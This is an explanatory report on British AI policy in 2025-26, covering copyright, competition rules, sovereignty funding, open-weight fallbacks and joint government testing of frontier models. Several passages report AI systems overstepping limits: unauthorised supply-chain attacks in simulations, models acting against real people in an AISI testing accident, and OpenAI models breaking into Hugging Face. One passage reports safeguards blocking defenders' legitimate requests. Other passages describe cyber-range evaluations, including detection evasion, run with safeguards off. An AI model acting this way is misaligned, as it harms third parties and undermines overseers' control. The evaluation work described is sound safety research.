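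Britain extended its rules to chatbots, announced a ban on social media for under-16s and gave companies three months to stop children taking or sharing nude pictures on their phones, threatening to legislate if they failed. Narayan boasted in October of having stood up to "the richest man in the world". Demand from parents and MPs of every party drove these measures, and American complaints do not seem to have slowed them. The complaints may have had more effect on the AI Security Institute, whose renaming in 2025 distanced its work from arguments over speech.

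### Competition rules

A 2024 Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give the largest digital platforms "strategic market status" and then set rules for how they treat customers and rivals. In October 2025 the CMA gave that status to Google for its search engine, and to Apple and Google for their mobile systems. Like the digital services tax, the law applies to companies of any nationality, but the first ones given the status were American.

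The government softened its approach to competition, though more through appointments and procedures than through the law. In early 2025 ministers forced out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whom they saw as an obstacle to growth, and replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The May 2026 King's Speech included a Competition Reform Bill, which SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes as making the CMA's investigations faster and more predictable and cutting unnecessary burdens on business.

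American technology companies wanted a less assertive regulator, and their trade association said so when the technology memorandum was suspended. But ministers were telling all regulators to do more for growth at the time, and British companies also dislike slow investigations. Critch and Luke treat the chair's removal as part of that domestic campaign. The evidence suggests that business lobbying in general contributed to the removal, and there is little evidence that the White House was involved. Gurr's appointment did not spare the American companies, since the regulator designated Apple and Google months after he arrived.

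### Copyright and AI training

A developer that copies books, articles or pictures to train a model in Britain needs the copyright owners' permission, unless an exception applies. In a consultation that began in late 2024, the government preferred a new exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It would have let developers use any work they had lawful access to unless its owner had opted out.

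Musicians, writers and publishers strongly opposed the idea because it left them to police the use of their own work. The chair of a Lords committee told Kendall, in a hearing published by UK Parliament, that the overwhelming majority of respondents to the consultation wanted AI companies to pay for training data and that very few supported any new exception. Ministers also admitted that nobody had found a workable way to let owners opt out or to show them what a model had been trained on, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’*.

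On 18 March 2026 Kendall (2026) published the copyright report that Parliament had required. The report dropped the broad copyright exception with an opt-out, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). In July a minister told the Lords that neither the creative industry nor the technology industry had supported that plan, according to Westminster Brief. Developers presumably disliked having to honour the opt-outs.

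This was the clearest change of course in any of these disputes, and AI companies lost the prospect of easier training in Britain. The cause was domestic, as creative industries are one of the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and their supporters in the Lords had fought over the issue for more than a year. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that in November 2025 one peer told the government that failing to bring forward a bill would demonstrate the influence of big technology companies. No copyright bill has followed either, so by that peer's test the companies still had some influence. In July Kendall described the policy as paused. She was still considering rules on transparency, on labelling AI-made work and on copies of people's faces and voices.

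The old law has little effect on American developers. Narayan told the Labour conference that copyright made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this was an exaggeration. Developers can lawfully train on licensed material or their own, and a company that copies without permission will normally face a civil claim from the owners, not a prosecution. Narayan's claim is partly right, because licences for enough text to train a large model would be difficult and expensive to get.

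But a company can avoid the problem by training abroad. Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued Stability AI in the English courts for copying its pictures to train an image generator. By the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that claim. American laboratories already train elsewhere and sell the finished models to British customers. Requiring companies to disclose their training data before they can sell in Britain would affect these laboratories much more, and could well provoke another American complaint. In July the minister would not commit to such a requirement.

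### OpenAI's shelved data centre

In April 2026, a few weeks after Kendall's report, OpenAI shelved plans for a data centre in Britain. Accounts attributed the decision to the cost of energy and uncertainty over copyright.

The timing supports copyright as an explanation for the cancellation, since the government had just dropped the exception that would have made training in Britain safer. But data centres also run finished models for customers, and the Getty case suggests that running an American-trained model in Britain carries much less copyright risk. OpenAI could have used the site for that alone. Copyright would be a strong reason to cancel only if the company had meant to train models there.

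Electricity is a large cost for a data centre, whatever its computers are doing. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so each extra penny per kilowatt-hour adds nearly £9 million to its annual bill. British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world. Narayan told MPs that chips account for 70% to 75% of a data centre's value, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Chips cost much the same in every country, so electricity is one of the few large costs that depend on where a company builds.

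Energy is therefore the better explanation of the two, though neither is complete. In July Narayan credited the government's AI growth zones with more than £28 billion of private investment, which came from companies that face the same copyright law. The zones also offer cheaper electricity. Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, has argued that American firms benefit too much from this. OpenAI may have had better uses for its money. A company also has nothing to lose by blaming British policy, and might win a concession.

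OpenAI did not win a concession on copyright, and ministers have not revived the exception. If cheaper power brought the project back, that would settle most of the argument about OpenAI's reasons. If OpenAI still stayed away despite cheaper power, copyright or its own finances would be the more likely cause.

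## Britain's programme to depend less on American AI

In April 2026, the month OpenAI shelved its British data centre, the government opened a £500 million fund for British AI companies, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, gave a speech on AI sovereignty. The term usually means a state's ability to secure the AI it needs without depending on decisions taken abroad. Ministers had a narrower aim. They wanted British firms to make things that the rest of the AI industry needs, so that other countries would have a reason not to cut Britain off. They did not expect Britain to build its own rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

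### What ministers mean by sovereignty

In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI on 28 April, Kendall (2026) said sovereignty for Britain meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in areas of national priority. She said some countries take it to mean building everything themselves, from power stations and chips to models, while others take it to mean having their own rules and institutions, but she adopted neither definition. She wanted Britain to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", a partner that others could not replace. To achieve this, the government would back British AI companies and work more closely with other middle-sized powers. She ruled out isolationism and said Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment.

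Ministers kept to this position after the June export ban. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords on 16 June that sovereignty meant having leverage over key parts of the supply chain, with technologies "that no one else can live without". In a letter to another peer on the government's behalf, Lord Leong wrote that no country could fully replicate the global supply chain behind modern AI. In July Narayan said he wanted chips made in Britain because most of the leverage lay there, according to The Digital Sovereignty Brief's *The model broke out and then broke in* (2026).

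For this to work, a British company must make something American AI firms need and can't easily buy elsewhere, and the British government must be able to stop the company selling it to them. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, meets the first condition, since its designs are in almost every smartphone and in more and more AI servers. But Britain let the Japanese group SoftBank buy Arm, and Arm's shares now trade in New York. Narayan cited Arm's case as the mistake to learn from.

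The policy's critics mostly complain that it is vague. The minister's list of priority areas in June covered much of the industry: efficient computing, new AI laboratories, health, scientific discovery and the checking of AI systems. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported that in July a Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim" and called for an "over-arching plan". That month the House of Lords Library (2026) noted that Britain had no explicit sovereignty strategy.

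The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, also wrote to Narayan in July, but its letter was not published until October. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that the council defined sovereignty as having enough influence over AI to meet the country's goals, capture the economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the council also wanted ministers to decide where dependence was acceptable and to put one official in charge of coordinating investment. Deciding where dependence is acceptable is the hard part, because it means telling some industries that the government will not protect them.

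### Where the money goes

The £500 million fund, called Sovereign AI, works like a venture capital firm inside government. It typically buys a stake of £1 million to £10 million in a young company, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. Companies it supports can also get free time on national supercomputers and visa decisions for foreign staff within one working day. Its early investments included Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, a laboratory founded by David Silver, formerly a leading scientist at DeepMind. In October the government pledged another £60 million.

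In June the government added a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. According to its announcement, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the plan includes £750 million for a new national supercomputer, of which £400 million is for chips. IT Brief UK reports that the machine is due in 2030 and that another £120 million will help British companies design and test chips.

The most unusual part is a promise to spend £150 million of the chip money on new designs from start-ups and British firms. A start-up with an untried chip struggles to raise money without customers and to find customers without a finished chip. An advance order gets it past both problems. Officials planned to spend the £150 million in the summer of 2026 on inference chips, which run trained models. The remaining £250 million will buy more specialised chips, with no stated advantage for British firms, as Raconteur's *UK AI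 growth funding* points out. The state-owned British Business Bank also promised up to £150 million to a fund for hardware companies based in Britain. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor, will lead the fund.

The £180 million procurement scheme makes the state an early customer for small British AI companies. They develop a product for a public body, test it there and keep the intellectual property. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two contracts on 2 December. Arondite, a defence company, gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword gets £2 million to give government access, over 18 months, to leading open-weight models running on computers in Britain. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

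Together the contracts use less than 3% of the scheme, and a new round opens on 7 December. They address the events of June more directly than anything else in the programme. An organisation is at much less risk from a letter like the one Anthropic received if it can change models in a day and has one running on a machine that no foreign government can order its supplier to turn off.

### The assessment of August 2026

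The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk that ordinary users, including British companies, would lose access to the newest American models, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site. The work went to the new business department. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access* reports that the assessment was to cover the economic damage and the cybersecurity risks if Anthropic's and OpenAI's new versions became unavailable, and that officials expected to finish within weeks. The government does not appear to have published the result.

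A British government source told the Financial Times that losing new models "even for a few weeks" would hit the economy. This seems exaggerated for most businesses. A company waiting for a new model can still use the old one, so it loses only the benefit of the improvements, and only if its competitors abroad adopt the new model immediately. The exceptions are businesses that sell products built on the newest model, and security teams facing attackers who have it. An order that switched off models already in daily use would do far more damage.

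Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not shut out foreigners without also shutting out Americans. He also warned that Washington might use access to AI as leverage. His reason for encouragement applies only to models on general sale, and it may not last even for those, since an AI company that expects more export restrictions has good reason to start checking its customers' nationality. Anthropic chose each customer for Mythos 5.1 in September, so it could easily have given that model only to Americans.

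### A model made in Britain

The government's definition of sovereignty leaves little room for a national AI model, and several groups think this is a mistake. Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Lords in June that the institute could lead a team to train one "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". He said the team could use data from the BBC and the Met Office and would respect copyright. He also said the AI subgroup of the Council for Science and Technology was convinced. But in its published letter, the council only asked ministers to consider the institute's open-source model. The minister promised Tarassenko a written reply.

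A few million pounds would not produce a competitor to the current American models. Even GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost far more in 2023, and although a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, American companies benefit from that too. The promise on copyright would add to the cost, because the developer would have to license much of its text. A cheaper model might still be good enough to sort medical records or answer questions about benefits, and officials could inspect how it was made. It is much easier to justify as a public service tool than as insurance against losing Claude.

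In June the London company Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) lists BT, BAE Systems, Lloyds, NatWest, the London Stock Exchange's owner and PwC among the firms that signed up to help design it. Cosine is training it from scratch on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, with computing time from the Sovereign AI programme. Customers will run it on their own machines and send no data outside. Cosine aimed to have the model ready by the end of 2026 and planned to start with work such as security testing, money-laundering checks and legal document review.

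Cosine had raised only $8 million, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*, though its coding models had beaten those of OpenAI and Anthropic on independent benchmarks. They also work with COBOL and Ada, old programming languages that banks and defence systems still use and most AI tools handle badly. So a specialised British model could be the best choice for some jobs even if it isn't near the frontier overall. The partners' commitment is modest, since they have signed memoranda covering the design phase but have not agreed to buy the finished model.

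Cosine has domestic competitors. Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal* describes another pair of British firms that plan to train models of up to about 256 billion parameters and host them in British data centres. The article predicts that the leading American models will outperform them.

In September Cosine, BT and others wrote to the government asking for at least £20 billion over five years in public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment, according to ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. That is more than 12 times the £1.6 billion in the fund and the hardware plan combined. Many of the signatories would presumably receive some of the money, and one of them, HPE, is American. They also made a cheaper request, that no critical public service should depend on a single model, supplier or cloud. The government could write this into its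 contracts without training a model.

### Falling back on open-weight models

The cheapest way for Britain to protect itself against losing access to American AI is to be ready to use existing models that anyone can download. The Economist argued in July that countries other than the superpowers should build data centres and keep "a credible ability to switch to open-weight models". The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a British laboratory to prepare for such a switch. The laboratory would adapt open models for health and science and build safety tools that government departments could share.

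Whether this is good insurance depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best available estimate, four to seven months, but it covers only hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It is still plausible that open models lag further on longer tasks, which would matter to a business that wants AI agents to work unsupervised.

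AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. This lag would hardly matter to a bank that uses AI to summarise documents, but it would put a security team at a real disadvantage when trying to find flaws before an attacker does.

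AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 came out two months after those models and did not match them, so the lag behind Mythos was still growing when AISI published. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on general tests, which suggests the gap may not have widened for long. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public.

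The open models cost less. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

Defenders have already needed an alternative to American models in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the legitimate requests because they looked like hacking. No government was involved. The engineers instead used GLM-5.2 on their own machines, The Digital Sovereignty Brief reports.

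These models are Chinese, and Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on them "for obvious reasons". Running a model on British computers addresses the fear that data will leak to China, since nothing goes back to the maker. But the maker could still have trained flaws or biases into the model, and these are hard to find even with the weights. Chinese companies could also stop publishing new models. Britain would keep the ones it had, but they would fall further behind each month.

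Open models also need computers to run on. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign companies own or control most of the rest. If Washington ordered American cloud companies to stop serving Britain, a downloaded model would be of little use to a business that rents all its computers from them. This is a good argument for the supercomputer, which will not arrive until 2030, and for contracts like Doubleword's in the meantime.

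### Small sums

OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and The Economist concluded that a state-backed attempt to match them with much less money "would be doomed". The fund and the hardware plan total about $2.1 billion, roughly a fiftieth of what either company has raised.

The government says it isn't trying to match them, which is a fair answer on models. Supporting a chip start-up costs much less than training a frontier model. Kendall argued that different AI tasks increasingly need different chips, which gives newcomers an opening, and that 5% of the world market would bring Britain $50 billion a year in revenue by the early 2030s. Reaching that target would take far more than the £120 million Britain has set aside for chip design, and most of the money would have to come from private investors.

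A better complaint is that the money is spread thinly. ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* reported that, before the October Budget, UKAI called the fund and the plans useful but said they needed to be joined into one strategy. A policy of becoming indispensable should favour a few large bets, because being fairly good at five things gives no leverage. Ministers reply that they are backing areas where Britain is already competitive. They might also say, with some justification, that nobody can tell in advance which start-up will become the next Arm.

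### American companies in London

Shehadi reports in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that Anthropic was planning London offices for 800 employees and OpenAI was doubling its staff there from 200 while Kendall was promising less dependence. Ministers had celebrated the billions in American investment announced alongside the technology memorandum. Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, complained that the government was focused on the largest companies and said Britain should not become "a vassal state".

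Kendall answered that public services and the economy need the best technology. Leong similarly wrote that Britain would lose out on the economic benefits of AI without the most capable models. Saqib Bhatti, a former Conservative technology minister, went further and told Shehadi that Britain should work with the Americans "rather than trying to reduce dependencies".

American offices bring jobs, and some of their staff will leave to found British companies, as Silver did after DeepMind. They also bid up the pay of the engineers that British start-ups need. But they don't make access to American models any more secure, because the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. A British engineer in a London office would have lost access too. The government has good reason to want the offices for the jobs and start-ups they bring, but it should not count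 them as progress towards sovereignty.

### Favouring British suppliers

A scheme that reserves government contracts for British companies is protectionist by the usual definition. In September, British officials used the word "protectionist" about American firms that kept their models within the United States. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham went beyond AI on taking office, promising to use "public procurement to back British industry".

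Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee in April that the government buys on value for money, security and quality of service. The state would act as an early customer only for "a subset of promising AI startups". The two contracts so far, worth £5.1 million, fit that description, and neither shuts an American company out of an existing market. But several people at a parliamentary roundtable of policymakers and industry members warned that public buyers often favour large foreign suppliers, according to City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*.

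The United States has weak grounds to object, since it has had Buy American rules for its own government since the 1930s, but it may object anyway. If Burnham applied his promise to large contracts for cloud computing or office software, American companies would lose substantial revenue. They would also have a much stronger complaint than they have about the digital services tax, which applies regardless of nationality. In Britain, a hospital that had to buy a weaker British product would provide a worse service. The procurement scheme limits that risk by testing products before anyone depends on them.

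### Which dependence the programme could reduce

The programme could most help organisations that need uninterrupted access to AI and can accept less capable models. Within a couple of years, government departments could have open models on British machines and systems that let them change supplier, and banks and defence companies may have a specialised British model. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports that an industry taskforce called Project SAIL wants the government to require fallbacks for public services that rely on frontier models run by their suppliers, starting with healthcare. Microsoft executives' support for the taskforce's report suggests that American suppliers can accept this kind of sovereignty.

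The programme can do much less for businesses and security teams that need the newest model on the day it comes out. An open-weight fallback leaves them months behind. Britain might one day use leverage to persuade Washington to treat them better, but that leverage will take years to build, and Britain could lose it if a foreign buyer acquired the company that provided it. Ministers can block some takeovers on national security grounds, but the fund's small stakes would not be enough on their own to block one.

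Even a British chip that American companies needed would have given Britain limited leverage. In June it would not have repaired Fable's filters, and American officials ruled out exempting any single ally from the export ban. It might have helped more in September, when the White House was making an informal request that it could easily have dropped.

AISI would gain least from this programme. Narayan's letter described the institute as one of Britain's sovereign capabilities, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says it gives the country a standing "that capital cannot buy". But the institute needs access to American models before release, often with their safeguards off, and no supercomputer or British model can replace them. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access instead of leaving it to commercial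 contracts, and that they put the risk of losing access on national risk registers. A guarantee would cost far less than a supercomputer, but Washington would have to agree and would probably want something in return.

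## Joint testing between national AI institutes

In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes made a written agreement to test advanced models together, share research and model access, and lend each other staff, AISI announced. In September 2026 the White House nevertheless asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

### The first joint tests

The institutes' first joint test examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls this joint testing, but each institute ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quoted the institutes' description of them as "separate but complementary tests". The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards.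 The published biology results came only from the American institute, which also used a language model to grade the answers in its safeguard tests, according to the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The UK and US AI safety institutes published the results of their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's public release. Anthropic could use the findings before launch, but customers had to wait for the report. A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December.

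AISI's blog lists no joint pre-release report on an American model after that one. The two institutes kept testing the same products. Anthropic says each attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before the company launched models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The accounts of these tests came out separately.

The companies' schedules may matter as much as the change of US government, which came when Trump took office a month after the o1 report appeared. AISI has often had only a few days with a new model, which leaves little time to coordinate with another government.

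Companies still see some use in having two government testers. Microsoft signed testing agreements with both CAISI and AISI in May 2026. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, says that testing for national security risks needs expertise "uniquely held by institutions like CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK". The British agreement also covers how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations, which the American one apparently does not.

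### A joint test of a Chinese model

In July 2026 the two institutes published another joint assessment, of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The institutes could not have prevented the release, but they could tell governments what cyber capabilities hackers would soon have access to.

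One of the two tests they used was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

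The other test was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had used on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. With so few attempts, the number of finished attacks is weak evidence, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of over 40%. The average step is better evidence, and it is consistent with the ExploitBench results.

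David Sacks had held up Kimi K3 as a sign that the United States was losing its lead through caution. The institutes found the model well behind the American models at hacking, the capability that had prompted Washington's reviews. They called their results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a few tests. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the American models' safeguards had to be switched off for the comparison.

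In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, yet the Kimi K3 assessment appeared on an American government website a month later. Either the halt was narrower than reported or officials made an exception. An exception would have been easy to grant, because the assessment showed a Chinese model trailing American ones and disclosed no American company's secrets.

### The international network

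Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint international exercise that tested AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names that year, so dropping it from the network's name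 probably made membership easier for the Trump administration to defend.

Within days of the announcement, the United States suspended the technology memorandum, under which AISI and CAISI were to work more closely. The United States stayed in the network, and AISI still listed it as a member in July 2026.

The network mostly works on testing methods and leaves the testing of particular models to its members. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agreed in San Diego that testers should decide a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, state their uncertainty, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. The members did not agree on how much testers should disclose, or on how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

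The network, which Britain coordinates, finished its first guidance document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping proper records. It builds on a publication from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, so much of the technical groundwork is American.

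In a paper on disclosure for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute favoured as much transparency as possible but would withhold details of biological, chemical and hacking tests, because the details could help attackers or leak into the training data of future models. That seems right, but it means outsiders can't repeat the tests that governments worry about most. Governments can check each other's work on those tests only by sharing the details privately, which depends on how well they get on.

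AISI also made bilateral agreements to work with France's computer science institute, Inria, and with Canada's AI safety institute in 2024, with Australia's in May 2026, and with Germany in June 2026. The Australian agreement covers testing methods and research findings. None of these partners can arrange early access to a new Claude or GPT model.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time AISI used the test. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, told the Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

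The five-hour run in the headlines took 5 hours and 18 minutes, cost about $50, and was the fastest of 12 attempts. All 12 succeeded, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median as 15.4 hours and $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

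AISI's earlier networks contained a route that their designers had planted for the attacker to find, but the Zero Energy network did not. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network had separate systems for offices, administrators and research, and its machines ran security software.

The models began with a connection to the network but no login. AISI's only instruction was to get the password hash of the research system's chief administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone. The models worked out the rest by forming theories about the network, designing experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in earlier tests.

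Several of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- No person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' stronger protections for passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies use.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, so in effect they began as intruders already partly inside the network. AISI plans to fix the error and to test models from both inside and outside the network.

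AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is only partly fair. Bigger budgets or better tools might have got more out of the models, but the setup error helped them, and AISI can't yet say how they would do without it. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network with the same error, so the jump between models looks real.

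The NCSC used the findings the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks by themselves. He told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to fix flaws within hours. Since AISI puts open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier on these skills, he expected attackers to have a downloadable equivalent of Astra during 2027. He warned that the test did not show that a model could get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he conceded that only the urgency of the advice was new.

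This finding seems to have changed the official advice a little, unlike the Mythos Preview result in April. The advice tells firms to discard a risk analysis that is only a year old, which requires some supporting evidence.

### What a second tester adds

Irregular, a private security firm, had also tested GPT-6 Astra around its launch in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's later tests, the same model broke into a hardened network in all 11 attempts.

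The two results may not conflict. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error helped the model. AISI also let each attempt run for a very long time, and the two organisations had shown earlier in 2026 that testers who give a model too small a budget underestimate its hacking skills.

OpenAI's view of Astra was closer to AISI's than to Irregular's. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", meaning that with the right tools Astra could exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Anyone who had read only Irregular's assessment might have concluded that a well-defended company had little to fear from the model.

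Irregular tested how well the models avoid detection, which AISI did not. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. AISI's Zero Energy test had nobody for the models to avoid, so it could not show that the new model was no better at hiding than the old one. Irregular's result supports Haigh's caution about security teams, and it shows how a second tester with different methods can cover what the first one missed.

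A second tester can also publish when the first one can't or won't. On 28 September, during the dispute over British access, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust.) CAISI may well have known this too, but the public and most foreign governments can't learn it from CAISI while its officials are under orders not to publish.

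If the United States alone had announced that a Chinese model lagged behind American ones, many governments would have discounted the finding. AISI's name on the Kimi K3 assessment makes its result easier to accept, though perhaps not for the Chinese government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. They also point out that several other national institutes and independent testers, some of them American, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

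Shared software makes it easier to repeat someone else's test, but a fault in the software affects everyone's results. The same is true of shared test networks. AISI designed the network "The Last Ones" itself, so the joint assessment did not independently check it. The two institutes learn most from each other when they bring different tests, as they did in 2024.

### The case for a single tester

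The best argument against duplicate testing is that testers need secret information. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon or a break-in technique is dangerous, a tester has to know what attackers can already do, and governments classify much of that knowledge. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the National Security Agency (NSA) takes part. A second tester without the same knowledge might raise false alarms or miss a real danger, but sharing the knowledge would create another place from which it could leak.

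Each extra tester also adds a place where something can go wrong with the model. In an accident at AISI in July 2026, models it was testing acted against real people and organisations. On 1 October, AISI published an account of the security changes it had made since and of "the work that remains".

Testing by two institutes also takes up more of a company's time in the few days before a launch, when its engineers are busiest. Findings are only useful if somebody can act on them, and while the Commerce Department can take a model off the market by letter, AISI can only advise the company.

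These points are reasonable, but no existing tester fits the description. CAISI has the NSA's help but far fewer technical staff than AISI. AISI is better known for its published work but has no powers. It also has some access to secret information through its work with the NCSC, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Combining the strengths of both in one body would mean choosing a government to run it, and no other country would have a say in what that government published.

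Duplicate testing costs little compared with what the companies spend. AISI's biggest expense is probably the time it takes to design good tests. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time it was used. At that pace, one institute may not be able to replace its tests as fast as models solve them. Institutes therefore have reason to divide the work of building tests and share the results, which would give them much of the saving of having a single tester. The 2024 agreement would allow this, but there are political obstacles.

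### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, four days after the Zero Energy results, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves announced a far more sensitive discovery. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes their joint statement that they "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

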